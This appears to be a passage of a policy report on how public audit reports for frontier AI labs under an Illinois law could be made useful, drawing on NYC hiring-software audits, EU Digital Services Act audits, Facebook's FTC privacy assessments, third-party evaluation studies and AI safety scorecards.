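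Cooley expects audits to increase confidence among customers and investors, but warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives managers a reason to fix faults before the auditor arrives, but also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to push for a vague report.

### New York City: few employers posted an audit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has forbidden employers to use certain AI hiring software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and "information about the bias audit is publicly available" (quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The auditor compares how often the software favours candidates of each sex and ethnic group. The law sets no pass mark, so it relies largely on publicity to discourage bad results.

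In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and the required notices to candidates from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only software that plays a large part in the decision and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. An employer that posted nothing might have no such software, might have decided that its managers' involvement exempted it, or might be ignoring the law.

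City officials weren't much better at finding violations. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while city officials had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, which is when applicants most needed the city's help.

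Illinois should largely avoid this problem. The state will have only a few labs on its list, so a journalist could check every listed lab's website in an afternoon. A company might dispute that it had used enough computing power to be covered, but a missing report from OpenAI or Google would be obvious.

### The EU: plenty of bad results, and mixed improvement

The DSA's audits of the largest online platforms and search engines are a better test, because nearly all of the companies publish them. Auditors rate compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and usually give an overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds, though KPMG itself audits some of these platforms.

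| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are nearly useless for comparing platforms, because almost all of them failed in both years. Counts of the first-round failures differ: KPMG's chart shows 84%, or 16 of the 19 services, but Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted 18.

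Results varied by duty. Negative opinions on the platforms' public archives of advertisements fell from roughly 63% to 19%, and those on recommender systems, which choose what users see, disappeared. But platforms did worse at promptly telling people what they had decided about reported content and how to appeal, where negative opinions rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG found limited evidence that the platforms' short-term fixes in this area would last.

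It's hard to know how much publication contributed to the improvements, because the platforms also had another year of practice, four services were new to the audits, and the Commission was running its own investigations. One of those investigations led to the Commission's €120 million fine on X in December 2025. Albert (2025) notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the Commission's fines rest on its own legal findings.

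X also shows how a company can improve its results without improving its conduct. In the first round, its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on how it managed risks to society, which no other platform received. X declined to carry out the recommendations and then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, X had no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round. BDO still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the investigations, but the auditors of Facebook and Instagram, faced with the same problem, gave no overall opinion. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the rounds, so switching auditors can't explain the whole trend.

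Even specialists struggle to read the reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe this year's documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library that people can question through an AI assistant. When their article came out on 1 December, some of the 2026 documents were still missing. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how reports on eight platforms covered one narrow duty, letting influencers label paid posts, and found that the auditors had documented it in very different ways. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the 19 first-round audits and found significant problems with how auditors had verified the platforms' transparency practices.

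Some companies put up with a bad report. This year FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Criticism from campaigners seems to have had little effect either. Liberties, a civil rights group, recommended improvements after platforms published their first risk assessments in 2024, but found no meaningful change in how the next set dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

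Official guidance may have done more. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with them. These are only written comparisons, but they give auditors and readers a common benchmark.

OpenAI will soon have to publish one of these audits. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), and the company has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Its first audit report will probably appear in late 2027 or early 2028, before any Illinois report covering a full year. The report will cover OpenAI's duties under EU law, not its Preparedness Framework, but it should show how the company responds in public to an auditor's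 criticism.

### Facebook: a clean report during a scandal

In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to have an outside assessor check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The order settled charges that the company had deceived users about privacy. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017.

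During those two years, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data about its users. The company later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The public could read only a heavily redacted version of PwC's report, and learned the scale of the problem from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee in 2018. Publishing the full report wouldn't have helped much, because its conclusion was reassuring.

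In 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and set stricter rules for assessments of its privacy programme. The assessor now has to gather and test evidence independently rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say. In 2023, the FTC proposed tougher restrictions on the company, including a ban on profiting from data about minors, and cited several gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in the privacy programme.

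A largely confidential assessment can therefore lead to official action if the assessor does enough testing and the regulator can read the full results. Illinois officials have no right to the full results, so a good public summary is more important there.

### How AI companies have responded to outside findings

The closest evidence on AI labs comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. It collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The study classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that a test had revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.

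Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response in which the company described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

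The 86% of serious findings counted as having no response may include faults that labs fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. The study also covers evaluations, not audits. Still, outsiders can't hold a lab to account if they can't tell whether it fixed a fault. The Belfer Center's researchers suggest formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up. Illinois requires labs to publish an auditor's findings but not to respond to them, so findings from a compulsory audit could also go unanswered.

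### Audits and scorecards

Outsiders already grade labs without seeing their internal records. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, compares nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
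|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

This table is easier to use than any published audit. A customer can understand it in a minute, and it puts all nine companies on the same scale. The institute keeps most indicators the same from one edition to the next, so readers can see that Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

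The experts can't verify what a company says about itself. A lab that tests carefully but publishes little may get a worse grade than one that writes well about mediocre tests. The index credits Anthropic for committing to third-party audits, whereas an auditor would check whether the audits had happened. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a small difference between two companies' grades may not mean much.

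Other scorecards are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) uses 65 criteria to assess what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to. This is useful for identifying weak promises, but it can't show whether the companies kept the promises they made.

Audits could make scorecards more reliable. If auditors published a rating for each protocol, the institute could grade labs on verified conduct and warn readers when a high pass rate came from an undemanding framework.

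### What should stay confidential

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. If an auditor discovers wording that gets past a lab's filter against biological weapons, a detailed report would give attackers that wording. A description of how the lab stores its model weights could help a thief. Employees may also speak less freely to auditors if their managers could identify them from a published account, and rivals could copy research methods that took a lab years to develop.

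None of this justifies hiding that a finding exists. The auditor could publish the finding's severity and whether the lab had contained the danger, and hold back the technical details until the repair had passed a retest. Security researchers similarly often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. A fixed limit matters because a lab could otherwise keep the details secret by never finishing the repair.

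Voluntary reviews sometimes withhold much more from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer block publication so that the public learns only that a review took place. These clauses may persuade a reluctant lab to take part, but a compulsory audit doesn't need that incentive. The same paper points out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Illinois does better here by requiring labs to describe and justify their redactions.

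Different readers can also receive different amounts of detail. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that a company using a frontier model should learn how the model performs in the company's own setting, without receiving the developer's trade secrets. The board and the responsible state officials should see everything in an annual audit. Illinois lawmakers could give officials the full report, which the Act already protects from freedom of information requests.

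### A summary that people could use

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends a public statement with required sections on what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limitations. An annual audit also needs to show what went wrong and whether the lab has fixed it. If Lab A had 40 protocols, its summary in March 2029 might look like this:

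| Item | Lab A's summary |
|---|---|
| Opinion | Qualified. Lab A substantially complied, except that it removed contractors' access to model weights late. |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2028 |
| Confidence | Reasonable assurance that Lab A followed its procedures. No opinion on whether its safeguards were adequate. |
| Results | 33 protocols met, two partly met, one not met, four not testable |
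| Most serious finding | Major. Lab A removed 46 of 160 contractors' permissions late, one by 71 days. The logs show no use after expiry. |
| Repair | Lab A closed the accounts on 16 January. The repair is unproven until a retest after 15 August. |
| Refused access | None |
| Weakened or dropped commitments | None |
| Redactions | 11 passages: nine on security systems and two on trade secrets. None changes the auditor's opinion. |

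Lab A would publish the summary, but the auditor should write it or at least approve the wording. The auditor is the only outsider who can confirm that the redactions don't hide a worse result. Lab A could add comments underneath, as long as they were clearly marked as its own.

Companies are hard to compare without a common format, even when they report willingly. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, companies use a flexible format to describe how they manage AI risks. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that this flexibility helped a wide range of organisations take part, but made their reports harder to compare and left it unclear who the reports were for.

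The Illinois agency could put all the labs' summaries on one page. From 2029, it must publish an annual report on safety incidents and other relevant information, but the Act doesn't require that report to compare audit results. If the agency doesn't put the summaries together, the Future of Life Institute or a newspaper could, provided the labs haven't each chosen a different format.
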